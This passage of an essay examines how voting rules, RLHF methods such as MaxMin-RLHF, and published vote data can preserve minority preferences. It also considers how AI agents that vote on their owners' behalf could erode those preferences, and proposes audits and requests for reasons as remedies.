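A rule called proportional approval voting meets the standard. It compares possible lists of statements. Each person gives a list 1 point for the first statement on it that she approves of, half a point for the second, a third of a point for the third, and so on. The list with the most points wins. Suppose the list has five places, and 60 people approve of one set of statements while 40 others approve of a different set. The larger group gets three places and the smaller group two, while a popularity ranking would give the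 larger group all five.

If half of the 40 delegate to agents that copy the majority, the recorded split becomes 80 to 20 and the smaller group gets one place. If all 40 do, it gets none. Under this rule, a minority loses places gradually as its recorded votes fall, which is better for it than a popularity ranking, but the result still depends on accurate votes.

Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, compared such rules on real discussions about protest in the United States. They counted a person as unrepresented if that person approved of nothing on the list. On controversial questions, proportional rules generally left the fewest people unrepresented when the list was very short. Ranking by popularity did no better than choosing at random, and rewarding agreement across political groups fell between these and the proportional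 rules. Only two of the six questions were controversial, but the results held up on data from an online citizens' assembly in the UK.

Remesh, which supplied the US data, already uses a model to fill in votes that people didn't cast. People rarely get through a long list of statements. In a Taiwanese consultation on ride-sharing that Halpern and colleagues cite, the average participant voted on about 11 of 197 statements. A declared agent could fill in the rest based on its owner's votes. The organiser could audit the agent by hiding a few of those votes from it and checking whether it predicted them correctly.

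### Training for the worst-served group

A developer can also protect minorities during training. In a method called MaxMin-RLHF, the developer trains a separate reward model for each group of annotators, then trains the chatbot to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst. This should help a group that the majority would outvote in ordinary training.

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found in *SharedRep-RLHF* that the method struggles when the minority group is small, because a reward model trained on only a few people's choices is unreliable. In a test with film reviews, the majority preferred positive text and the minority preferred concise text. The minority had to make up about 20 per cent of the data before it did roughly as well as the majority. They propose using everyone's data to learn what the groups have in common, and each group's own data to learn only how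 it differs. This improved results by up to 20 per cent on one measure.

Delegation could undermine both versions. Suppose the developer knows which annotators belong to the minority, but half of those annotators use agents that choose the positive text. The reward model for that group would learn a mixture of the two tastes, and the chatbot would be trained to satisfy preferences that neither group holds. If the developer instead infers the groups from the answers, the annotators who delegate would count as part of the majority. A minority of 25 per cent would shrink to 12.5 per cent, well below the level at which MaxMin-RLHF worked in the test.

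*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) likewise argues for preserving differences between groups when training reward models, based on an experiment with controlled data. It also recommends auditing the training process before a developer releases a model. The audit would be more useful if it also checked whether agents had supplied the data.

### Publishing the dissent and asking for reasons

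Organisers can make lost minority preferences easier to find by publishing more than the winning statements. They could release every statement with its votes, including the statements that failed, and show the results for each opinion group. For declared agents, they could also publish the labels marking the agents' answers, the totals before and after correction, and the audited owners' own answers next to those their agents gave. Anyone could then recalculate the results without the declared agents or under a different rule.

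Polis already makes some of this possible. Gelauff's collection includes about 181,000 votes on statements that organisers later rejected. Of these, 89 per cent were real votes rather than the "agree" that Polis automatically records for a statement's author. Polis ignores all these votes when it forms groups but keeps them in the exported files. Gelauff recommends that organisers run their own analysis after voting ends, partly because nobody can exactly reproduce the reported groups from those files.

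If organisers publish everything, a rare opinion next to an age, a job and a town may be enough to identify someone from a minority. They can publish opinions without personal details and combine the results of very small groups, although that hides some of the differences they wanted to preserve.

Votes also leave out why people voted as they did. Two people might reject the statement "AI should never sound human", one because she likes friendly chatbots and the other because she would make an exception for people who ask. A one-sentence explanation from each would show the difference. The second woman's agent could also use her exception when answering related questions for her.

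An agent can invent a reason as easily as a vote, and its reasons may be as generic as many of the opinions on Habermolt. Organisers could therefore let agents vote but ask owners for the reasons, which they could write or speak in any language. Having to explain every vote would defeat the purpose of delegating, so organisers could ask about only one or two statements, chosen partly at random and partly from those where the agent had the least information about the owner's views.
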